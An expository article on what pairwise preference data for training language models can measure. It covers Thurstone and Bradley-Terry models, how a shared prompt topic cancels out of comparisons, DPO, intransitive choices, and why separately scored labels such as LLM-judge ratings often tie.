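# What a pairwise preference measures when both responses share a topic

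## Preference pairs, single-text labels and the question between them

A pairwise preference records which of two things someone chose after seeing them side by side. Psychologists have used such records to measure attitudes since the 1920s. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now collect hundreds of thousands of them. Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, but people can still say which of two answers they prefer.

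Each item in this data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the user's message), two responses to it, and a mark on the response that a judge chose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, writes each pair as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. Researchers usually call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". The judge may be a paid annotator, a member of the public or another language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model acting as judge may pass its biases into the data, and that a bare choice may hide how strong the preference was. The mark is the same whether the judge hesitated between the responses or found one of them appalling.

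Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. Each annotator read a prompt with four candidate responses and picked one. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons, each a single pick from four responses, and annotators wrote down a reason for 44% of them. One pick can yield three preference pairs, since the chosen response beat each of the others. One reason to ask people to choose a response rather than write the ideal one themselves is cost. Another, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is that people are often better at picking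 the better of two options than at writing a full response.

The main use of such data is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. The number of pairs can be modest. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some public and some in-house. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Evaluators also use preferences, for instance to rank finished models by the votes of visitors to a public website.

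A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. During training, developers adjust it so that the chosen response in each pair scores above the rejected one. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert calls this kind of training objective contrastive because it compares examples instead of treating each independently. The finished reward model still scores one response at a time, although it learned to do so only from comparisons.

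### A constructed example

In a constructed example, a user writes that their mother is 84 and can no longer manage alone, and asks whether she should move in with them or go to a care home. Response A recommends that she move in, because she looked after the user for years and children owe their parents the same care. Response B recommends the care home, because the user has a job, a marriage and their own health to protect, and nobody is obliged to give those up. The judge chooses A.

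Real prompts of this kind exist, but they make up a small part of what people ask chatbots. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a classifier on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The classifier identified 92 requests for personal advice. Two values conflicted in 23 of them, which is a quarter of the advice requests and about one in 430 of all the messages. The count is conservative because it leaves out conflicts that appear later in a conversation or in other kinds of task. Even so, most pairs in a general preference dataset are probably about something other than values.

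Responses A and B both concern an ageing mother, a household and the need for care. The contrast is everything in which they differ, and only the contrast can explain why the judge chose A over B, because both responses contain the shared part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make this point formally in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. If the judge's private score for a response is the sum of a term for the topic and a term for what the response does with it, both responses have the same topic term, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

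They then argue that the effect of the topic is rarely so simple. A good summary should be more concise than a good piece of creative writing, so the same difference in length can help a response under one prompt and hurt it under another. Similarly, the care-home topic gives A no advantage over B by itself, but it may well determine how much a warm tone or a reminder of what people owe their parents counts. Anyone studying the contrast therefore still needs to know the prompt.

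The contrast also includes differences other than values. Response A might be twice as long as B, or kinder, or correct about care-home fees where B is wrong. Lambert gives a pair of replies to someone panicking about a presentation. Both advise a little practice and some rest, but the first is brusque and the second sympathetic. A judge could easily prefer the second without holding any different view of what matters in life. The value signal is the part of a preference due to the values the responses express, as opposed to their accuracy, length or style.

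### Three kinds of single-text label

To find out which values a dataset favours, a researcher can have every response labelled. A single-text label is a category or score that a labeller gives to one response without seeing the other. Labellers may answer quite different questions when they assign these labels, and the care-home pair shows how much the labels depend on the question. The labels below are invented, like the pair.

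| Kind of label | Question for the labeller | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | Which values does the text concern? | family, care | family, care |
| Directional | Does the text support or oppose the mother's moving in? | support | oppose |
| Graded | How strongly, from 1 to 6, does the text express family duty, and how strongly independence? | 6 and 2 | 3 and 5 |

A topical label names the value that a text is about. The labeller who writes "family, care" twice has made no mistake, since both texts are about family and care. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) used such labels. Its annotators placed each text in one of seven categories, such as "Wisdom/Knowledge" or "Justice/Human & Animal Rights". Each text included the user's message as well as the reply. In one example, the user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want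 to do that?" The label is justice and rights. The reply mentions neither, so the category must come largely from the question, which the chosen and rejected responses share.

Another of their examples shows that a topical label can also fail to indicate which side a text takes. A user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests a way. The annotators labeled the exchange as civility and tolerance, but noted that its content was unethical and that it was among the chosen responses. A polite refusal to the same question could have received the same label.

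A directional label records which side of a topic a response takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question, a response and a topic, and had it classify the response's stance, their term for whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards the topic. If the question is whether a country should stop all immigration, a response that says yes opposes immigration and one that says no supports it, but the topical label for both would be "immigration". Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

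The weak point of a directional label is its target, which the researcher has to choose correctly. If the target is "the mother should move in", A and B get opposite labels. If it is "old people deserve good care", both responses support it, so they get the same label and the difference is lost again. The researcher must therefore know, or guess, where the two responses differ before labelling starts.

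Graded labels show how strongly a text expresses a value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring for others, achievement and tradition. They first marked which values a text involved on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, but found this too coarse for comparing a response with a particular user's priorities and moved to ratings from 1 to 6. They also told the rating model that a response does not express a value merely by naming it. A response containing the phrase "this supports benevolence" gets no credit for it unless it recommends actually helping someone. That rule matters for the care-home pair, because B could mention family in every sentence and still advise the user to put their own life first.

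A finer scale lets raters record a difference but does not guarantee that they will. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate responses one at a time. Some responses came from a model instructed to favour certain values, and others came from the same model without those instructions. On a six-point scale, ratings for the favoured values averaged 4.62 with the instructions and 4.44 without them. The 0.18-point difference is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but small.

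The alternative to all of these is a comparative label, a judgment of which of two responses shows more of some feature. Zhang and colleagues showed a language model both responses and asked which was more secular and which more traditional, with a third answer for pairs where the two were equal or the question did not apply. For the care-home pair, the question would be which response puts more weight on family duty, and the labeller would be unlikely to answer "both".

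### Measurable and expressed preferences

A preference dataset comes about in three steps. Someone draws a prompt, usually by having a person write it. Someone draws two responses to that prompt, usually from one or more language models. A judge then makes the choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the three steps as a product of probabilities, with p for the prompt, a and b for the responses and y for the choice:

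Pr(p) × Pr(a, b | p) × Pr(y | a, b, p)

The second factor is the probability of getting these two responses given the prompt, and the third is the probability of this choice given the prompt and both responses. Each factor can limit what we can learn about values from the data, and the second and third lead to two definitions.

A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the two responses in a pair, so that the dataset could show a preference about it. It depends only on the second step, and a researcher can look for it before any judge sees the data. If the language model had answered the care-home prompt twice with the same advice to hold a family meeting, the judge's choice between those answers could not show what the judge thinks of filial duty. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply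 that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model never produces the religious reply, no comparison in the dataset can show that preference.

This happens often. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, 15% of the sets had at least one response that leaned towards traditional values, which they describe as including religion, deference to authority and the ties between parents and children. The share rose to 60% when they instructed the models to write four responses representing diverse values. Response A, which talks about what children owe their parents, would probably count as traditional, so ordinary sampling might well have failed to produce the care-home pair. Topical labels would not reveal this, because a thousand pairs that set duty against independence and a thousand pairs of near-duplicates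 could all carry the label "family, care".

An expressed preference is a feature whose presence in only one of the two responses predicts which was chosen. It depends on the third step and takes many pairs to establish, so one judge's choice of A shows little. If responses that stress duty beat responses that stress independence in 70 of 100 such pairs, the dataset expresses a preference for duty. The definition uses "predicts" because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a feature can correlate with people's choices without causing them.

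### Two questions

We need to ask separately whether the labels distinguish A from B in the care-home pair and, if they do, whether that difference was the reason for the choice.

The first question concerns only the responses and the labeller, so a researcher can answer it without anyone having chosen between the responses. In the constructed table, topical labels don't distinguish the two responses, but the other two kinds of label do. We can't infer anything about the judge from the topical labels' failure, because the judge may have picked A purely out of a belief in family duty even though both responses are labelled "family, care".

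Labels can correctly describe how two responses differ without explaining why the judge preferred one. Suppose the directional labels correctly read "support" and "oppose", but the judge preferred A because its tone was kinder. An explanation based on the labels would then be wrong. More pairs help only if tone and stance do not always change together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that when two features are perfectly correlated in the data, no analysis can separate their effects, and that separating them under strong but imperfect correlation takes a great deal of data. If the model that wrote the responses always writes warmly when it recommends taking a parent in, a preference for duty and a preference for warmth will produce the same choices.

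The judge's circumstances can mislead in a similar way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask a chatbot specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and prefer the detailed ones. Lay users ask different questions and may prefer different answers. Because the same people write the prompts and judge the responses, the experts' taste for detail can look like one that all users share. Similarly, people who ask whether a parent should move in may already feel a duty to offer.

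Researchers can also ask judges to explain their choices, as the Community Alignment project did for nearly half of its comparisons. A note such as "it put her mother first" would be better evidence of a value signal than any label on the responses. But these notes are often short, and Movva and colleagues warn that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately. For example, a judge who chose response A for its kind tone may sincerely report that it had the better values.

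## What Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's models recover from comparisons

One choice does not show how strong a preference is, so researchers who want to measure how far apart two items are collect many choices and fit a model that converts vote shares into gaps between scores. The two classic models are Thurstone's, from 1927, and the Bradley-Terry model. Both give the distance between two items but not the position of the pair as a whole.

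### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting twice may change their preference. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he explained this by supposing that an item evokes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it. He defined his scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The mean of the distribution is the item's scale value, S. The standard deviation, s, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, measures how much impressions of the item vary.

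In any one comparison, the judge has one impression of each item and picks the item that seems better at that moment. The item with the higher scale value can still lose if its impression happens to be unusually low or its rival's unusually high. Thurstone's law follows from the ordinary formula for the variance of a difference:

S1 − S2 = x × √(s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Here x is the normal deviate for item 1's share of the votes. It is 0 if item 1 wins half the time, 1 if it wins 84% of the time and 2 if it wins 98% of the time. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together within the same judgment. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. A vote share therefore gives the gap only as a multiple of that standard deviation. Finding the gap itself requires knowing or assuming the two spreads and r.

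The full law has too many unknowns to solve, because every new pair can add its own r. Even if r is the same for all pairs, Thurstone calculated that a scale needs at least five items, which give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. He therefore described five cases with different assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets r to zero and makes all the spreads equal. With the common spread as the unit, the law becomes S1 − S2 = 1.4142x. Thurstone thought this good enough for "rather coarse scaling".

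The assumption of equal spreads can easily be wrong, as Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). He imagined three samples of handwriting, with the spread of judges' opinions one and a half times as wide for each sample as for the one before. 71% of judges prefer the second sample to the first and 71% prefer the third to the second, but the gap between the second and third is one and a half times as large as the gap between the first and second. Spreads probably differ among chatbot responses too. People may largely agree about a bland list of care options and disagree sharply about an appeal to filial duty.

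Thurstone meant the law primarily for one person who judges the same pairs many times. He extended it to groups in which each member judges each pair once, and used Case V this way in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. The extension requires the group's impressions to follow a bell curve too. He considered this assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of the item. Questions about values may well split a group like this. If half the judges think that children must take in an ageing parent and half think the opposite, responses A and B will each get 50% of the votes, the same result as if every judge were indifferent.

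The law does not require any judgment to be correct. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explicitly describes the vote shares as proportions of similar judgments, so the method works for qualities that nobody can measure physically. That makes it usable for questions like the care-home one.

### What a shared topic does to the vote

A judge who compares the two care-home responses just after a difficult phone call with their own mother may find both more moving than on another day. Thurstone described the same effect for handwriting, where a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes r positive. A shared topic can also make r positive whenever reactions to it vary from day to day or from judge to judge.

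Each impression then has three parts: the scale value, a fluctuation common to both responses and a fluctuation of its own. The common fluctuation cancels when the judge compares the two, so only the separate fluctuations can lead the judge to prefer the response with the lower scale value. If both spreads are 1 and r is 0.8, the common fluctuation makes up 80% of the variance of each impression. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.63, compared with 1.41 at r = 0.

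The table applies Thurstone's formula to two responses with a true gap of 0.5 and spreads of 1. The last column is the gap a researcher would calculate from the votes using Case V, which assumes that r is zero.

| Correlation r | Votes for the better response | Gap according to Case V |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 64% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 94% | 2.24 |

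The better response's share of the votes rises from 64% at r = 0 to 79% at r = 0.8, although the gap has not changed. Applied to the 79% share, Case V would give a gap of 1.12, more than twice the true one. A lopsided vote can therefore come from two responses that are alike in most respects, so that a small difference decides nearly every comparison. This makes the difference easier to detect, but it is a source of error when estimating how large the difference is. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a study would need about 100 judgments to detect the 64% preference and about 22 to detect the 79% one.

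The correlation can also be negative. Thurstone noted that a judge who finds one sample unusually fine may think less of the other by contrast. He expected this effect to be weak for complicated objects such as handwriting, so he thought it safe to set r to zero for them. But this was a conjecture, and it gives no reason to think that the common fluctuation is weak when two responses discuss the same emotional subject.

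A topic that affects every judge equally on every occasion does not change r. It shifts both scale values by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ernst Zermelo introduced the other model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, review what statisticians now know about it. The model gives each item i a positive strength g_i and assumes that the odds of i beating j equal the ratio of their strengths. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons for every one it loses, or 75%. In terms of probability:

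P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

Strengths have to be positive, which is inconvenient, so statisticians usually write each as the exponential of a score u that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of i then gives:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

The predicted vote depends only on the difference between the two scores. Item i wins 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 62% when it is 0.5 and 88% when it is 2. If we add the same constant to every score, all the strengths are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratios and the predicted votes stay the same. Votes therefore can't determine the constant, however many we collect. Statisticians fix it by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one item's score to zero.

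The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to Case V. Fang and colleagues explain that it can also be derived by treating each item's impression as its score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The impressions therefore have equal spreads and no correlation, as in Case V. The model also has the same difficulty with similar items. The 64% and 79% votes in the table came from the same true gap, but the model would turn them into gaps of 0.57 and 1.30.

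### How the topic cancels

The formula makes it easy to check Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's point that a shared topic cancels. Write the score of response y to prompt x as a topic part t(x) plus a response part v(x, y). For the care-home pair:

u(x, A) − u(x, B) = [t(x) + v(x, A)] − [t(x) + v(x, B)] = v(x, A) − v(x, B)

Suppose the care-home question engages people so much that both responses score highly, 5.5 for A and 5.0 for B, while two responses to a question about printer settings score 1.5 and 1.0. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so the model predicts that 62% of judges will choose the higher-scoring response on either topic. Someone who has only the votes cannot tell that people value one pair of responses far more than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves in general that a shift in the reward that depends only on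 the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

The part that cancels can include the judge's values. If both responses take equal care over the mother's safety, the judge's concern for safety adds the same amount to both scores, so comparing them doesn't measure that concern.

A topic can still affect the choice by changing how much a difference between the responses matters. In the invented labels for the care-home pair, family duty is 6 in response A and 3 in response B. If each point of family duty adds 0.2 to the score, A scores 0.6 higher and gets 65% of the votes. If the user had asked who should look after a neighbour's cat, each point might add only 0.05, and the same three-point difference would give A 54%. Because the topic multiplies the difference, it has no effect on the vote if both responses express the same amount of family duty, however important duty is to the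 question.

### One unknown constant for every prompt

Fang and colleagues treat a set of comparisons as a graph, in which the items are points and a line joins any two that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons links every pair of items, then one convention, such as making the scores add up to zero, fixes all the scores. Two chess players who have never met can still be ranked through shared opponents. But if two chess clubs never play each other, each club's scores include a separate unknown constant, so the scores don't show whether the best player in one club would beat the worst in the other.

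Preference pairs join only responses to the same prompt, so they can't place responses to different prompts on a common scale. Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of choices between chatbot responses. On those figures, each response appears in one comparison, and the graph consists of 160,000 separate pairs, each with its own unknown constant added to both scores. Only comparisons between responses to different prompts could connect them.

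A researcher who tried to estimate a separate score for each response would face a second problem. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. In a pair with a single vote, the winner has never lost, so the fit keeps improving as its score rises towards infinity. Recent proofs show that if comparisons fall at random among all the items, the estimates for every item become reliable at roughly the density where the comparisons link all the items together. For 320,000 responses, that is about 13 comparisons per response, with opponents drawn from any prompt.

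A reward model avoids separate scores by computing them all with one function. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe the simplest version, which multiplies each feature of a prompt and response by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it to preference pairs is the same as running a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Only weights that affect those differences can be estimated. The care-home pair might involve three features:

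- "The prompt is about family" has the same value for both responses to any prompt, so the difference is always zero and preference pairs contain no information about its weight.
- "The response recommends taking the parent in" is true of A and false of B, so pairs like this one help to determine its weight.
- "The response shows concern for safety" may be equally true of A and B but differ between responses to other prompts. Those other pairs determine its weight, which then raises the scores of A and B by the same amount.

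A shared function can thus learn from some prompts and predict choices on others, so Fang and colleagues do not regard the disconnected graph as a problem for reward models. But they are concerned with predicting choices between responses to the same prompt, and these choices do not determine the overall level of the scores. In the simple model, the weight on "the prompt is about family" could take any value. A neural network can represent far more complicated functions of the prompt, so it has even more freedom to raise or lower all the scores for one topic. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that such a shift does not affect Bradley-Terry training, even when it depends on features that the responses share and not on the prompt alone. Training on ratings of single responses does constrain the shift, because it penalises a model whose average score for a prompt differs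 from the average rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts, using responses that people had rated for helpfulness. The share was about zero for the human ratings, so people rated the responses to different prompts as about equally helpful on average. It was between 34% and 64% for six reward models. Pairwise training cannot fully explain these higher shares, since three of the six models were trained on ratings. But scores can depend heavily on the prompt even when people's ratings do not, and a researcher who compared scores across topics could mistake this dependence for a difference in values.

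Statistical theory for these models is still incomplete. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that earlier theory does not carry over directly, because one network has to score every prompt and response. Fang and colleagues list several newer proofs that such reward models converge on the right answer as data accumulates. However, they describe methods for testing a feature's effect, or putting a confidence interval around it, as largely undeveloped for models that combine features with a separate score for each item. Without further assumptions, these models cannot separate the effect of an item's fixed property, such as a response's stance, from the item's own score. An estimate of how much judges value family duty therefore depends on the assumption that the listed features explain the whole score.

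The spreads in Thurstone's law raise a similar difficulty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response both an average score and a spread. The paper proves that preference pairs alone cannot determine both, but that pairs combined with two "anchors" can. An anchor is a fixed threshold together with the probability that a single response, taken on its own, exceeds it.

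### The same cancellation in direct preference optimization

Developers who adjust a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model often use direct preference optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual training goal, which is to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before preference training. They write π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability in the reference model. The best possible model for a reward r is then:

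π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate because it is a sum over every response the model could give. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, that term is the same in both responses' scores and cancels, as t(x) did. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so developers can train on the pairs directly.

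Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best language model. The missing constants therefore don't affect this kind of training, which depends only on how responses to the same prompt score relative to each other. Their method in effect chooses the constant for each prompt that makes Z(x) equal to 1. This choice is a convention, like making chess scores add up to zero, and doesn't measure how much judges care about the topic.

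### Choices that no set of scores can reproduce

Both Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model give each item one score and assume that choices depend only on the differences between scores. This is a strong restriction. Four responses make six pairs, whose vote shares could take any values, but the models have to fit all six with only three independent score differences.

Both models imply a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. Neither model allows a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

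Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people choose in cycles, consistently and predictably, under certain conditions, one of which is that the options differ in more than one respect. Suppose someone can have a 50% chance of $100, a 54% chance of $96, a 58% chance of $92, a 62% chance of $88 or a 66% chance of $84. If they ignore differences of four percentage points, they will prefer each gamble to the next one because its prize is larger. But the first and last differ by 16 points, which is too much to ignore, so they prefer the last to the first. A judge of chatbot responses could do something similar by choosing the kinder of two responses whenever they are about equally accurate. Over several comparisons, the small losses in accuracy could add up to one that is too large to ignore.

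Researchers disagree about how often individuals really choose in cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines his data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking.

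Preference datasets usually pool many judges, and a group's preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose the care-home pair gains a third response, C, which recommends hiring a carer at home. If a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset consists almost entirely of comparisons between A and B, A will score well above B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, in general, when the model cannot fit people's preferences exactly, the scores depend on which responses were sampled for comparison.

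### Similar responses

Similarity causes a different kind of violation, which is especially relevant to responses on a shared topic. Suppose judges divide evenly between A and B in the care-home pair, and a third response is a copy of A with one spelling mistake. Perhaps 95% of judges prefer A to the copy, since the mistake is the only difference. But few judges who agree with A's advice would switch to B because of a spelling mistake, so B might beat the copy only 51% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these results, because it gives A and B equal scores and puts the copy 2.94 below A, which means that B should also beat the copy 95% of the time.

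Thurstone's full law can account for the example. The impressions of A and its copy are almost perfectly correlated, so a tiny gap decides nearly every comparison between them, while the same gap hardly affects comparisons with B. Case V rules this out with its simplifying assumption that r is zero.

Strong stochastic transitivity fails here because it requires B, which ties with A, to beat the copy at least as often as A does, which is 95% of the time. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) credits Tversky and Edward Russo with proving in 1969 that this property is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives. For pairs, independence means that if one option does better than another against some third option, it does at least as well against any other. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings in which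 strong transitivity fails but a moderate version holds. In the moderate version, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X must beat Z only about as often as in the closer of those two results. The spelling example fits this version. He and Natenzon criticise earlier models for ignoring how different the options are.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, start from the related idea that options with the same difference in value are easier to compare when they share more features. Measures based on this idea, and on how close one option is to being better in every respect, predicted people's errors and inconsistencies in experiments where they chose between two options, including lotteries and payments at different times. The direction of the effect agrees with Thurstone's formula, though long written responses may behave differently.

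The spelling example also shows why a large score gap is poor evidence of what people care about most. Correct spelling would have a gap of 2.94. Family duty would have a gap of zero because judges disagree about it, although many of them may feel far more strongly about duty than about spelling. Measuring how strongly they feel requires other evidence. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, because people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. It compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those of one annotator, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% of the data to predict choices as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

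Similarity can distort the data further when judges pick one response from several, as they did for Community Alignment. In a well-known example that Fang and colleagues mention, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should not make the car less popular, but the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options predicts that the car's share will fall from a half to a third. Suppose that a prompt has four responses, one that recommends taking the mother in and three near-copies that recommend a family meeting. Judges divide evenly between the two kinds of advice, and those who want a meeting choose among the copies at random. The first response gets half of the picks and each copy gets a sixth. If a researcher splits every pick into pairs, the first response beats any given copy three times out of four, which gives a score gap of 1.10,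 although judges would divide evenly if they saw only those two responses.

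## When two separate labels can be subtracted to give the difference

Votes on a pair directly measure the gap between its two responses. A researcher could also try to estimate the gap by having labellers score each response alone and then subtracting one score from the other. Schools do something similar when they subtract a pupil's autumn test score from the spring one, and psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust the result.

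Subtraction recovers the difference between two responses if four conditions hold:

- The label measures an attribute in which the responses differ.
- The steps of the scale are smaller than the difference.
- Both responses get their labels on the same scale.
- The errors in the labels are small compared with the difference.

The care-home example shows how the kinds of label compare. Response A recommends that the mother move in, and B recommends the care home. Suppose another response recommends that she move in for a trial month and puts less emphasis on what children owe their parents. The scores are again invented.

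| Label | A | B | Trial month | A minus B | A minus trial month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical: is it about family? (yes = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Directional: does it support moving in? (support = 1, oppose = −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Graded: family duty, from 1 to 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the topical labels always gives zero. The directional labels distinguish A from B, but not A from the trial-month response. The graded labels distinguish all three if the labeller's errors are small.

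### Attributes that both responses share

The zeros in the topical row are correct, so a more careful labeller would not remove them. Economists often encounter attributes like this when studying choices between several options. Their standard model, the conditional logit from McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), predicts choices from the attributes of the options.

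*Multinomial Choices and Event Counts*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of shoppers choosing between three shopping centres. A centre's value to a shopper depends on its distance from the business district, its number of stores and the shopper's income. Income is the same whichever centre the shopper picks, so subtracting one centre's value from another's removes it and leaves only the differences in distance and stores. Income can still matter if its effect varies between centres, for instance if richer shoppers are especially keen on one of them. Similarly, the topic of a preference pair is the same for both responses, so it cancels out unless its effect differs between them.

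*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of such models, gives an example closer to the problem of labels. People who choose between a bicycle and a pony decide mostly by whether they prefer animals or machines. If they choose between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, that taste has almost no influence, however strong it is. The label "machine" would be accurate for both bicycles but would not help explain the choice between them.

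Epidemiologists create the same situation deliberately. In a matched case-control study, they pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age, for example, and then look for other differences between the two. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting such research, warns that the effect of the matching factor "can no longer be studied", so a study that matches on age can't show whether age causes the disease. The usual analysis gives each matched set its own constant. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* explains that this constant absorbs everything the set's members share.

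A preference pair resembles a matched set in which the chosen response corresponds to the patient, the rejected response to the healthy person and the prompt to the matching factor. The STROBE guide also describes overmatching, where the matching factor is so closely tied to the suspected cause that people in the same set tend to have the same exposure. Sets whose members have the same exposure contribute no relevant information. Two near-identical responses to the care-home prompt would be an overmatched set, and no label could help. A and B do differ, so the researcher only needs a label for something other than the topic.

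### Steps wider than the difference

A label can measure the right attribute and still fail to show the difference between two responses. If the labeller only records whether a response expresses family duty at all, A and B both get a yes, although their graded scores are 6 and 3. Asking more labellers wouldn't help if they all answer yes for both.

The wider a scale's steps, the more often it misses a difference between two responses. If two responses differ by half a step and are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, they will land in the same category half the time and in neighbouring categories the other half. If they differ by a fifth of a step, they will tie 80% of the time. The average difference over many pairs is still right in both cases, because the pairs rated a full step apart make up for the ties. This no longer holds if most responses fall into one category.

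Language models that score responses tend to give them similar scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several models rate responses one at a time, ten times each, and found that the ratings gathered near the top of the scale. Chosen and rejected responses received similar average ratings. In one case, the ratings agreed with GPT-4's preferences 92.6% of the time if ties counted as agreement, but far less often if the chosen response had to score strictly higher.

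In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how such ties affect the selection of the best response. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot responses, with four responses to each prompt and a reference score for every response. GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random.

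Landesberg then compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 saw both responses and could answer A, B or tie, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison also detected many differences that the separate scores had lost. In the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

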